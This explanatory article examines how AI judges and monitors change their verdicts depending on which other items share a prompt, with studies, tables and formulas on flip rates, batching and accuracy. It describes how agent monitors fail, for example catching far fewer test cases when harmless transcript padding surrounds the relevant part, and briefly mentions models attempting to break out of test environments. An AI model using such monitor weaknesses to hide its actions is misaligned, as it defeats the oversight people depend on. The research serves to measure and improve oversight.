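# Cross-contamination between inputs judged together by AI overseers and monitors

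## What is cross-contamination between inputs?

Cross-contamination between inputs occurs when one item changes an AI model's verdict on another, even though it carries no evidence about that other item. A teacher makes a similar mistake when marking down an ordinary essay because the one before it was brilliant. The models are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies and researchers use them to grade answers, moderate comments and monitor other AI systems, and often give them several items at once. Doing so assumes that each verdict would be the same whatever other items were included. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests that assumption and notes that people who rely on it rarely state it.

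### Judges, monitors and scalable oversight

A judge is a language model that returns a verdict or score on an item, such as an answer, a comment or a document. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the judge's input as the item together with a type of evaluation, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The output is a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation and advice for improvement. Developers use these judgments to score models on benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that developers also use them as training rewards, which make some of a model's outputs more likely and others less.

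A monitor is a judge that looks for harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system or its users. The items it judges are often transcripts, which are records of the messages, actions and tool results of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two uses of monitors in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One monitor works in real time during evaluations. When it flags an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors reviewed the transcripts of recent evaluations afterwards.

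AI overseers and monitors are used because people cannot check all AI work in full. The problem of how to supervise such work is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews proposed methods, several of which break a hard evaluation into parts that people can manage or replace some human judgement with AI feedback based on written principles. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

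Monitoring large volumes of activity is routine. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a pipeline in which monitors flag suspicious agent activity inside the company, a second stage discards 95% of one monitor's flags, and about 30 transcript summaries a week reach a researcher. People at the end of such a pipeline mostly see what the models pass on, so if a verdict changed for a bad reason early on, nobody may notice.

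### Why operators put several items before one model

Developers usually have a judge assess several inputs together to save money. A judge needs its instructions every time, and when the inputs are short, the instructions make up most of the text. Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* uses the example of a platform with a billion 100-character posts a month, and the guide's list of unsafe categories and their definitions is many times longer than one such post. When moderation can wait, the guide advises putting many messages into one prompt so that they share the instructions. It warns that larger batches may slightly lower quality.

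Other operators want the items side by side because the question concerns how they compare, or what they add up to.

From here on, "batch" means several items in one prompt, with one verdict for each. Anthropic's *Batch processing* uses the word for up to 100,000 separate requests that a customer submits together. Cross-contamination requires items to share an input, and those requests don't, because the system handles each one independently.

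### Five arrangements

The batch just described puts **many items in one prompt**. Anthropic's moderation guide includes a template in which a program numbers the messages, lists them with the unsafe categories, and asks for a single structured reply identifying the messages that break the rules. An item's neighbours are the other messages in the list, and its slot is its position in that list. The operator wants the same results that separate calls would have returned, at a lower cost.

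**Successive items in one conversation.** The judge grades answers one after another, while the earlier answers and verdicts stay in the conversation. Research that Xie and Alanwar review found that judges drift with the polarity of earlier turns, and that models carry earlier decisions forward when they decide a series of cases.

When a judge picks the better of two summaries or ranks a whole list, its verdict on each candidate should depend on the others, but not on the order in which the prompt shows them. Li and colleagues add that comparisons and separate scores can disagree. A judge may give A five points and B four, yet not prefer A when it sees both together. Its preferences can also be circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

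An AI judge may have to score one item on several criteria, such as whether an essay is accurate, well organised and grammatical. The operator can send each criterion in a separate call or send the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language-model judges both ways but treated separate calls as the primary setting, following earlier work that recommends them as a guard against halo effects. A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality influences their ratings of others, and psychologists described it in human raters a century ago. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as a residual correlation between the scores on different criteria. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median judge, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed a stronger halo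 effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. These figures depend heavily on the calibration method, so they support little beyond a comparison within each set. This effect is related to cross-contamination between items, but it occurs between questions about a single item.

**Some monitors read many sessions to reach one overall verdict.** Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the site or one of thousands in a fraud against advertisers. Their system condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens, then places hundreds of these summaries, typically from a single user, in one prompt and asks for a report on the overall pattern of use. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues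 (2026) do something similar across accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They distinguish a standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time, from a cross-context monitor, which receives related sessions together and decides whether the current request belongs to a larger campaign.

### Separability

The property that an operator of the first arrangement takes for granted has a name and a definition. A judge is separable if an item's verdict stays the same whatever its neighbours, their order and its own slot. Xie and Alanwar write c for the context of an item, which consists of its slot, its membership (which neighbours share the prompt) and the order of those neighbours. Y_i(c) is the level that the judge gives item i in context c: a harm level from 0 to 4, say. The judge is separable if

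Y_i(c) = Y_i(c')

for every item i and every pair of contexts c and c'.

The same condition can apply to yes-or-no decisions. If a moderation system removes every comment at level 2 or above, a comment that moves from level 3 to level 4 is still removed, so decisions can be separable even when levels are not.

Separability is a demanding property, because it fails if an item's verdict differs between any two contexts. It does not require verdicts to be correct, so a judge that called every comment harmless would be perfectly separable. It is slightly stricter than freedom from cross-contamination, because it also rules out effects of the item's own slot. The formula compares only batches of the same size, so whether a batched verdict matches the verdict on the item alone needs a separate check. Separability is similar to the "no interference" assumption in causal inference, under which a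 treatment given to one person does not affect the outcomes of others.

The same model can occasionally give a different verdict on the same prompt, because rounding in the hardware varies with what else the machine is processing. A fair test of cross-contamination has to measure that noise and compare the effect of neighbouring inputs with it.

### Why writing from left to right does not guarantee it

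To grade a batch of 25 items, a program joins the instructions and all the items into one text. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, based on all the text so far. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the model always adds the most likely token and then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

When the model comes to its first verdict, all 25 items are already in the text. At the twelfth verdict, the text also contains the eleven verdicts before it. Let x be the texts of all k items and y_0, y_1 and so on the verdicts in the order of writing. The probability of the complete set of verdicts is then

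p(y | x) = p(y_0 | x) × p(y_1 | x, y_0) × … × p(y_{k−1} | x, y_0, …, y_{k−2}).

A judge is separable only if each factor depends on one item's text alone. In the formula, every factor depends on all of x, and every factor after the first also depends on earlier verdicts. Other items can therefore influence a verdict through the text channel, which is what those items contain, or through the verdict channel, which is what the judge has already written about them. In a conversation with successive items, the text channel is narrower because the judge grades earlier items before later ones arrive.

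Telling the model to judge the items separately does not close either route. Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own, and the verdicts still changed. The instruction is itself more input, and it cannot remove the other items from the calculation. Training may still have taught a model to ignore the other items most of the time, particularly when the item being judged is clear-cut. The architecture therefore allows cross-contamination but does not make it inevitable, and only measurement can show how much of it a given judge has.

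### One student answer in three batches

One of Xie and Alanwar's cases comes from SciEntsBank, a collection of short answers to school science questions. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer is "The optimum condition is within the range of tolerance." The student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." A human grader marked this correct, which seems clearly right.

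The judge was Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It could grade each answer as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Each batch held this answer and 24 others.

| How the judge received the answer | Verdict | Probability the judge gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | 0.97 |
| Alone, with the item's label renamed | Correct | 1.00 |
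| Batch A, item 14 of 25 | Partial | 1.00 |
| Batch A, labels renamed | Partial | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | Partial | 1.00 |
| Batch B, item 15 of 25 | Partial | 0.85 |
| Batch C, item 8 of 25 | Correct | 1.00 |

Within batch A, the verdict stayed the same in the rows with renamed labels and a reworded instruction, but it changed when the batch changed. Those rows matter most here because language models are often sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt, which could otherwise explain the difference between "correct" and "partial".

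A rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would also have missed this, because the judge put almost all its probability on "partial" in batch A and almost all of it on "correct" in batch C. If the student needs a "correct" to get the mark, the mark depends on which other students' answers were in the batch.

This case cannot show what caused the change, because the three batches differ in their members, the order of those members and the position of this answer, any of which could be responsible. The authors also picked the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. In their larger samples, a new random batch changed between 11 and 22% of yes-or-no decisions on student answers and online comments for five small models. None of those items was an agent transcript, so it is an inference from the shared left-to-right mechanism that a monitor reading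 several transcripts in one prompt would behave the same way.

### What does not count as cross-contamination

Verdicts can properly depend on other items when those items are evidence. A monitor can learn something about one session of button-clicking from the thousand before it. The systems of Sumers and colleagues and Brown and colleagues are designed to use such evidence, so separability would be a defect in them. Whether something is evidence depends on the question. If two students give word-for-word identical answers, a teacher has reason to suspect copying but not to change either grade for correctness. In the example above, the 24 neighbours had no bearing on whether an optimum lies within a range of tolerance. Relevance will often be harder to judge with agent transcripts, since two sessions may share a user, a codebase or a goal.

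Models also miss things in long inputs, which is a separate problem from cross-contamination. In Anthropic's April 2026 report, a monitor that reasons in writing before it answers caught 87% on a difficult set of 20 test cases. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript came before the relevant part, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens followed it as well. Anthropic considers the last condition less like its actual setup, where the monitor runs many times over the course of one transcript. This looks like dilution, where the monitor overlooks more as the amount of filler grows. Cross-contamination can occur when the neighbouring items change but the amount of text stays roughly the same, and it can push a verdict in either direction. Moving an item from its own prompt into a batch of 25 both gives it neighbours and lengthens the input, so comparisons between batches of equal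 size are cleaner evidence of cross-contamination.

Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" to mean that benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data. The model then scores well because it has seen the answers, so its score is a poor measure of its ability on new questions. That leak happens during training and stays in the model's parameters. Cross-contamination between inputs happens while the model is in use, can affect a judge that has never seen any of the items before, and disappears once the items no longer share a prompt or a conversation.

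## How often does a verdict change with the other items in the prompt?

When small open models judge ambiguous texts, regrouping the same items into new batches changes about one in seven yes-or-no decisions. The share is lower for somewhat larger models and much lower when the items are easy to judge. The best measurements come from Xie and Alanwar, who also supplied the student answer in the last section.

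### Regrouping 2,000 items

They gave their judges three tasks of 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the judge rated social-media comments from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 (insults or harassment aimed at a person) or higher counted as harmful. In the grading task, it marked short science answers from SciEntsBank, and only "correct" counted as a yes. In the third task, it read Yelp reviews and estimated how many stars each customer had given, and four or more counted as a yes.

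For each task, Xie and Alanwar shuffled the items and split them into 80 batches of 25. They did this three times, so every item had three unrelated sets of neighbours. They also had each judge grade every item alone. The flip rate between two arrangements is the share of items whose yes-or-no decision differs.

As baselines, Xie and Alanwar made three changes that should not affect the verdicts. They renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, and ran identical prompts one at a time instead of several in parallel. The last change isolates hardware rounding noise, which flipped only 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading. The table compares the largest of the three baselines with the effect of a new random batch.

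| Judge | Harm: new batch | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batch | Grading: baseline | Stars: new batch | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4 (small) | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
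| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% | not run | not run |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.8% | not run | not run |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 4.3% | not run | not run |

On harm and grading, a new batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions for the five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, while the most disruptive trivial edit changed 4.2 to 8.4%. For the four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6 to 15%, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points above the baseline. When Xie and Alanwar used the reworded instruction throughout, a new batch still changed 6 to 21% of decisions across the nine models.

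These figures compare two batches at a time, which understates how many items are open to influence. Suppose a judge says yes to item i in a share p_i of all possible batches. Two random batches then disagree about that item with probability

2 × p_i × (1 − p_i),

because the judge can say yes and then no, or no and then yes. The expected flip rate is the average of this quantity over all items. An item that gets a yes in nine batches out of ten flips 18% of the time, and no item can flip more than half of the time. A flip rate of 11% therefore requires at least 22% of the items to get different decisions in different batches, and a flip rate of 22% requires at least 44%. Xie and Alanwar's counts agree with this. When they compared six batches for each item, between 24.5 and 49.9% of items received a mixture of decisions, depending on the model and the task. Rounding noise accounts for a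 little of that.

### Star ratings

Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a test of whether the effect was general. On both grading and star ratings, at least three of the five smaller models had to show a flip rate above the largest baseline, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 2 points or more. All five models passed on grading, but none passed on star ratings, where a new batch changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions, 1.4 to 2.0 points more than the baselines. They therefore claim that the effect is general only for judgements with real ambiguity.

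Yelp reviews are easy to judge. The five models reached an AUROC of 0.96 on star ratings, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other tasks. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random positive item above a random negative one.

Batching still affected the ratings. The number of stars changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but around four in five of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star line, such as from five stars to four. An operator who only sorts reviews into good and bad would hardly notice the effect, but it would matter more to one who uses the exact ratings. For a monitor of AI agents, the effect may depend on how many of its cases are as clear as a Yelp review. Blatant sabotage might be that clear, but an agent reading a file it was not quite told to read is more like the borderline comments. This is an analogy that none of these experiments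 tested.

### Batch size, confidence and model size

With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed from those the judge gave when it saw the item alone. With fifty items, 12 to 23% differed. Most of the disagreement is therefore already present with five items, and an operator who shrinks the batches to that size gives up much of the saving from batching for a modest gain in consistency.

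An operator also can't rely on the judge's confidence to find the vulnerable items. Xie and Alanwar counted a judge as unsure about an item if, grading it alone, it gave a yes a probability between 10 and 90%. Between two random batches, 14 to 38% of the unsure decisions changed, but so did 6 to 21% of the sure ones. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8%, depending on the model and task. Where it was 2.4%, more than nine in ten of the changed decisions must have been ones the judge had seemed sure about.

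The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less affected by the other items in a prompt. Xie and Alanwar compared three sizes of Qwen3 on an earlier sample of harm comments, although the middle one is a later release than the others. Renaming the labels changed 24.2% of decisions at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% at 4 billion and 1.1% at 8 billion. Moving items from their own prompts into batches changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8%. The 8-billion model was therefore affected by neighbouring items about as much as the 4-billion one, even though renaming the labels had almost no effect on it. On the main harm sample, moving items into batches changed 12.0% of decisions for the 14-billion model and 17.0% for the 32-billion one.

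In the other families, the larger model did flip less. Gemma-4's flip rate fell from 13.0% to 8.4% on harm and from 10.7% to 5.9% on grading, and GLM-4's fell by about five points on both tasks. But each of these families has only one larger model, and Xie and Alanwar ran it on different hardware and, for Gemma-4, with a different prompt format. They conclude that their data do not establish a trend with size.

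### Fewer harm flags in batches

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving the total number of yes decisions unchanged. GLM-4-9B flagged 48% of the harm comments whether it processed them one at a time or in batches, although 16% of its decisions changed from one random batch to another.

Other judges were more lenient in batches. The small Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments alone and 31% in batches, so a platform using it would remove over a third fewer comments after switching to batches. Granite's flag rate fell from 59 to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments: GLM-4-32B went from 66 to 49%, Qwen3-32B from 64 to 50% and Gemma-4-31B from 54 to 45%. Xie and Alanwar also cite Matter and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often as batches grew.

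The batched judge was not necessarily wrong about the comments it let through. Measured against human labels, Gemma-4's levels ranked the comments about equally well whether it read them alone or in batches, which is one reason an accuracy check can miss the change. The shift also depends on the model and is hard to predict. In the earlier sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments that target a race when it read them alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 49% of the same comments alone and 55% in batches. Two platforms using different models could therefore adopt batching and see opposite changes in how many of these comments they flag.

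### Screening studies for literature reviews

A systematic review aims to find every study that meets preset criteria, and it begins with someone reading thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to keep. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) gave this job to two models, the open model Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini, a cheaper commercial model from OpenAI. The models screened 6,642 studies from five software-engineering reviews, and each model judged every study once alone and once in a batch of 20. The researchers then repeated both runs with an extra sentence that gave the model the true share of relevant studies.

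Without that sentence, batching changed 5.6 to 26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 16.0% on average. For GPT-5-mini, the range was 1.3 to 14.0% and the average was 5.7%. The direction of the changes varied with how common relevant studies were. The last two columns below give the net change, in percentage points, in the share of studies the model included.

| Subject of the review | Studies | Truly relevant | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
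|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure in software engineering | 1,812 | 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| Quality of code comments | 2,048 | 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Detection of "code smells" | 1,527 | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| Certification of safety-critical machine learning | 955 | 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| Conflicts in model merging | 300 | 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

In the four reviews where relevant studies were scarce, Llama included more studies when it was given them in batches. In the first of these, it included about 141 more on net, although only 53 in the whole review were relevant. In the one balanced review, it became stricter. About 80 of its 300 decisions changed, all but about two of them from "include" to "exclude". GPT-5-mini also became stricter in the balanced review, but it became clearly more inclusive in only one of the others.

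Hida and colleagues suggest that a model reading 20 abstracts together may drift towards some intermediate proportion of inclusions. This is plausible when relevant studies are rare. If 2.9% of studies are relevant, more than half of random batches of 20 contain none, so a judge that tends to include something from every batch will include too much. A monitor that reads batches of mostly innocent transcripts would be in a similar position, and if it behaved like Llama, it would raise more false alarms. But this extrapolates far beyond the result, since half of the pattern comes from a single balanced review, and the five reviews differ in subject and size as well as in how many relevant studies they contain.

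In the review of code comments, batching changed only 5.6% of Llama's decisions, or about 114 studies. It moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", of which 29 were relevant, and the remaining changes all excluded relevant studies. So 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. The summary score still rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because it gives far more weight to finding relevant studies than to excluding irrelevant ones. Whether batching helped the reviewers depends on how much they mind reading the extra papers.

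Two features of the design make these flip rates harder to interpret than Xie and Alanwar's. Hida and colleagues compared single items with only one arrangement of the batches, so the flip rates combine the effect of the other items with that of a longer prompt. They also did not repeat identical calls, so they did not directly measure the models' random variation. The runs with the extra sentence offer a rough substitute. Adding it to the batches changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, which suggests very little random variation. This is surprising, since the same sentence changed 0.9 to 2.3% of decisions when studies were presented singly. For GPT-5-mini, it changed 0.9 to 9.3% of batched decisions, so part of that model's 1.3 to 14.0% may be random variation. Hida and colleagues report setting the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to 0 for both models, whereas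 the cost study *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) describes GPT-5-mini's temperature as locked at 1.

### Many criteria in one call

When a judge receives the whole rubric for one item at once, the text of the other criteria and the judge's verdicts on them can influence its verdict on each criterion. This halo effect can spread between criteria in the same way that cross-contamination spreads between items.

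Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two ways of asking while training small models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of criteria, such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". The judge received either one criterion per call or the full rubric in a single call, and for each criterion it wrote an explanation and then a verdict of true or false. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B (about 3 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion). Combining the two judges with two models in training and two subjects gave eight settings. A majority vote of three stronger models supplied the reference verdicts.

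Accuracy was lower with the full rubric in seven of the eight settings, and repeated calls agreed with one another less often in seven. The smaller judge became more permissive. It passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer failed. Its share of "true" verdicts rose at every position in the rubric, and much more in the early and middle parts than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed far less. The judges explained each verdict before giving it, so a written explanation was evidently not enough to prevent this shift in the smaller one.

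The lost detail mattered for training. Zhang and colleagues' method samples eight answers to a question and reinforces the ones that score above the others, so eight equal scores provide no training signal. When Qwen2.5-3B judged science answers, the share of groups with equal scores rose from 4.7 to 25.3% for one of the models in training and from 2.6 to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it rose from 6.4 to 6.6% and from 4.3 to 7.6%. The effect on the trained models was small. Full-rubric judging gave the better result in six of sixteen comparisons, and many of the differences were within the variation between repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many individual verdicts changed, so their results cannot be compared with the flip rates above.

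Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, likewise found that judges did better with one criterion at a time than with a whole checklist. Their test contains 3,486 verdicts on whether an answer had followed a particular instruction. They kept only cases on which four judges had disagreed when going through whole checklists, which probably exaggerates the gap. In 2,034 of these cases, the four judges became unanimous when they reconsidered the criterion separately and gave reasons. Pan and colleagues attribute the value of this step to less interference between criteria, but asking for reasons may also have helped.

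Rao and Callison-Burch used more recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges. They used 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion to test whether inexpensive classifiers could replace these judges, and reached the same conclusions whether the judges saw one criterion or the full rubric. This is mildly reassuring about newer models, but the conclusions are about how the classifiers compare with the judges, which can stay the same even if many individual verdicts change.

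### Newer commercial models

The nearest thing to a test on recent flagship models comes from another literature review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to screen 1,131 titles and abstracts on the social meaning of gaze. In one procedure, they split the records into files of about 100 and opened a new conversation for each; in another, they uploaded all 1,131 at once.

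GPT-5.4 made different decisions on 17.5% of the records when it received them all together rather than in files of 100. When Figalová and colleagues repeated the 100-record procedure without changing anything, 8.3% of decisions differed. Changing the procedure therefore added roughly nine percentage points to the model's own inconsistency, which is similar to the excess that Xie and Alanwar measured in much smaller models. GPT-5.4 also kept fewer of the 316 studies that later proved relevant, 211 when it received everything together compared with 261 when it worked in files of 100. Gemini 3's decisions differed between the two procedures on 37.6% of records, but there was no repeat run to show how much of this was noise.

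These numbers don't isolate the influence of neighbouring records. The prompt with all the records was more than ten times longer, so the models may have overlooked things in it. Figalová and colleagues never showed a model one record alone, or changed a record's neighbours while keeping the batch size the same. They say that they compared complete procedures and cannot name the cause.

Xie and Alanwar tested one closed commercial model, a classifier called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. On two collections of Chinese comments, moving from single comments to batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions. Running the same batches twice changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. Grouping the comments by topic at the same batch size changed 6.7% and 8.7%, slightly more than rewording the rubric did. Jev answers about each item separately, with the batch as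 shared background, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a language model that writes a list of verdicts.

Broader tests of commercial models have measured accuracy rather than how often verdicts change. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal and colleagues tested batching on eight production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, batches of 25 to 100 items lost less than two points of accuracy on most models. Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many decisions change. The models tested were also mostly the cheaper ones in their ranges, with reasoning switched off or set to low.

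There is some evidence that stronger judges are steadier. GPT-5-mini flipped less than Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-OSS-20B shifted less than Qwen2.5-3B. But Qwen3-32B did no better on harm than smaller models in its family, and GPT-5.4's decisions changed well beyond its own noise. The decisive experiment would put the same items into several random batches of equal size and use repeated runs to measure the noise. Nobody appears to have published it for the leading models of late 2026, or for judges that reason at length about each item before giving a verdict, which Xie and Alanwar's judges did not do.

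## Why can accuracy miss the effect, and what test finds it?

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change, because a verdict that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right. Most studies of batching have measured accuracy, and by that measure batching does well. Finding cross-contamination instead requires judging the same items in different batches and counting the verdicts that change.

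### The case that batching is safe

The accuracy losses of under two points mentioned in the last section come from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, which rests on almost a million classifications. Pipal and colleagues had eight models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of up to 1,000. Trained assistants had already labelled the tweets for relevance, framing, stance and topic. Six of the models lost no more than two points in batches of up to 100, and batches of 100 saved over 80% of the token cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. Only two small OpenAI models had severe losses, of 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, where many of their replies were also unusable.

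Batching can save enough calls to make a project feasible. Labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one tweet and one variable per call, but only 4,000 with 25 tweets and all four variables per call. Pipal and colleagues add that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between their human labellers, who differed on 6 to 21% of labels. Researchers already accept that much error in hand-labelled data.

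Screening for literature reviews gives similar results. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 references for a review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the 93 relevant references at every batch size below 790, and 98% when all 790 were in one prompt. GPT-5 found 97 to 99% in batches of 10 to 200, but failed to return usable answers at 400.

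Batching also cut total waiting time by a factor of up to 14 when Qu, Madden and Li (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*. Gemini 3 Flash sorted 100 film reviews with an accuracy of about 0.9, whether it read them one at a time or all together. That doesn't establish that it judged each review independently, although Qu and colleagues believe accuracy held steady because modern models are "powerful enough to judge each packed document independently".

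### Errors that cancel

Suppose a judge makes yes-or-no decisions on the same items in two conditions, A and B, and that each item has a correct answer. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of items it gets wrong in each condition, and e_AB the share it gets wrong in both. When the two decisions on an item differ, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The flips are therefore the items wrong only in A plus the items wrong only in B:

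flip rate = (e_A − e_AB) + (e_B − e_AB) = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

An accuracy check measures the errors in each condition (e_A and e_B) but not the errors they share (e_AB). For example, if each condition has 250 errors on 1,000 items and 180 of those errors are on the same items, accuracy is 75% in both, although 140 items are judged correctly in only one condition.

| | Right in B | Wrong in B |
|---|---|---|
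| **Right in A** | 680 | 70 |
| **Wrong in A** | 70 | 180 |

Accuracy is 75% in both conditions, yet 140 decisions changed. That number could have ranged from 0, if the two conditions had shared all 250 errors, to 500, if they had shared none. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired results like these, does not detect the effect because it only compares the number of changes in each direction, and here there are 70 of each.

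The formula also shows when accuracy is good enough. Two conditions can't differ on more items than their combined number of errors. In batches of 100, GPT-5 missed 3% of the relevant references in Fagerberg and colleagues' study and wrongly kept about 2% of the others, for an overall error rate of about 2%. If it were equally accurate after a reshuffle, at most about 4% of its decisions could change. This is good evidence that its decisions were close to separable on this task, but the task was mostly easy, with 651 of the 790 references classed as "easy exclude". The film reviews provide much weaker evidence, because with ten errors in each condition, up to 20 of the 100 decisions could have changed. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, 20 to 38% of decisions were wrong, so even with equal accuracy, up to 41 to 74% of decisions could have flipped, depending on the judge.

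When a judgement has more than two categories, the formula gives only a minimum, because a verdict can also change from one wrong category to another.

Compressing a language model to make it cheaper to run can also change its answers with little effect on accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which introduced the word "flips" for these changes, reports accuracy differences of two points or less in most cases, while some compression methods changed up to 13.6% of answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons from published results. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but still got different items right in 128 of those 145. These changes came from altering the model, not the prompt, so they show that accuracy can hide changed answers but are not evidence that neighbouring items cause such changes.

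Measures of ranking quality can also miss changes. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score several documents in one prompt for their relevance to a query. Five of the trained scorers ranked documents almost equally well. But when the documents were shuffled, the sets that each scorer placed above a cut-off overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 between orders, where 1 means identical sets.

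Even the narrower claim that accuracy is unchanged needs more data than many studies have. Failing to detect a difference can simply mean that the sample was small. Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed to show that two accuracies lie within a margin m of each other. For a test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, when the true difference is zero, it is

n = (2.49 × √p / m)²,

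where p is the share of items that are right in one condition and wrong in the other. In the example above, p is 0.14. A margin of two points then requires about 2,160 items. Qu and colleagues used 100 documents per task, and only 611 of Pipal and colleagues' tweets had topic labels.

### Why small shifts in score flip many decisions

Xie and Alanwar use a threshold model to explain why decisions change so much more than accuracy does. In this model the judge has a hidden score for each item and answers yes when the score is above a cut-off. Part of the score belongs to the item, and the rest is a random nudge, up or down, from the context. Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from context. If the cut-off is at the median, so that half of the decisions are yes, two random contexts give different decisions with probability

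arccos(1 − D) / π, which is close to √(2D) / π when D is small.

If context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. If it contributes 10%, 14.4% flip.

The number of flipped decisions grows with the square root of the variance that context adds to the scores. A shift changes a decision only if it moves the score across the cut-off, so the items at risk are those within about one typical shift of the cut-off. Their number grows in proportion to the size of that shift, which is the standard deviation, or the square root of the variance. Ten times the variance therefore causes only about three times as many flips, and halving the flips requires removing about three-quarters of the variance.

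AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the variance itself, so the loss is tiny when the variance is small. The results below apply Xie and Alanwar's formulas to a judge that would have an AUROC of 0.80 if context had no influence, with a cut-off halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative items.

| Context's share of the variance among items with the same true answer | AUROC | Decisions that flip |
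|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.799 | about 4% |
| 10% | 0.788 | about 12% |

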